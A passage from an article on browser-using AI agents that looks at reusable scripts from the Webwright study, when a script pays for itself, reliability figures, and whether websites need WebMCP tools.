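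These results are among the most relevant to services that have not prepared for agents, because the 136 websites were live and belonged to other companies, and Lu and colleagues didn't rely on them to supply tools. The success rates show that the lack of a machine interface seldom stops a capable agent from completing an ordinary task on a site that allows agents.

### When a script pays for itself

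At $2.37, a first attempt is expensive, but the agent can reuse the script. Let S be the cost of the first run, which completes the task and produces the script. Let r be the cost of running the script again, and g the cost of doing the task through the page each time. After n uses, the script has saved money if

S + (n − 1)r < ng

In the enterprise software tests, a browser agent with GPT-5.4 cost an average of $0.43 per task. If g is $0.43 and a rerun costs one cent, the script pays for itself at the sixth use. This is only an illustration, because the tasks in the two studies differ, but it suggests that scripts suit a repeated task such as a weekly grocery order much better than a single cancellation.

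The calculation assumes that the script keeps working. If the shop redesigns its order page after the third use, the agent has to repair the script before it has saved as much as it took to write. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that agents will need ways to check scripts before reuse and to notice when one has failed silently. For instance, a script could press a button that now only closes the form, then report that it had cancelled the order. If the shop publishes a tool, its own developers are responsible for maintaining it, though they may neglect it.

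Lu and colleagues also found it hard to decide how much each script should do. Very small scripts number in the thousands and save little work, while a script for a whole task may work only for that task. The researchers expect agents to use saved scripts for common steps and fall back on clicking when a page is unfamiliar.

Saved scripts may help weaker models most. Lu and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, could choose suitable scripts and complete tasks on websites where Webwright had already produced more than five scripts. This fits the earlier WebArena results with recorded click sequences. A strong model could therefore write the scripts once and leave the routine work to a cheaper model.

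### Do capable agents need special interfaces?

Nabors, who teaches a course on WebMCP, concedes that agents can operate websites without it, but thinks its advantage is that it is faster and easier. The Webwright results and the recent progress with screens support that concession. If an agent can already cancel order 1042 by pressing the button, a `cancel_order` tool doesn't let the shopper do anything new. As models improve, even fewer tasks should require a tool.

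The case for tools then rests on cost and reliability. An agent that completes 86.7% of tasks will complete all five of five tasks drawn at random from the same benchmark about 49% of the time (0.867⁵). In nekuda's tests, WebMCP agents succeeded in 97% to 98% of attempts, typically for about a cent or less. Those tasks were easier and the tools suited them unusually well, so the difference between the two studies overstates how much tools would improve results on a live site. But even a modest improvement would be worthwhile for an airline or bank that handles the same few requests thousands of times a day.

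Falling prices weaken the cost argument for machine interfaces when a shopper only wants to cancel one order. The savings will still matter to companies that run agents for millions of people, and their users will notice if an agent takes two minutes instead of eight seconds. These companies can't write the tools for other people's websites, which may be why OpenAI held a competition to persuade developers to write them.

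Better agents could also reduce a shop's reason to publish tools. If most agents already get through its checkout, tools would bring in few extra sales, and the shop would still have to maintain them. Nabors suggests that a site try WebMCP on one important task and watch the usage for three to six months. The shop couldn't tell from usage alone whether the tools had added any sales, because the agents might have bought the same goods through the page. It could find out by registering the tools for a random half of visits and comparing completed orders across all visits in each half.
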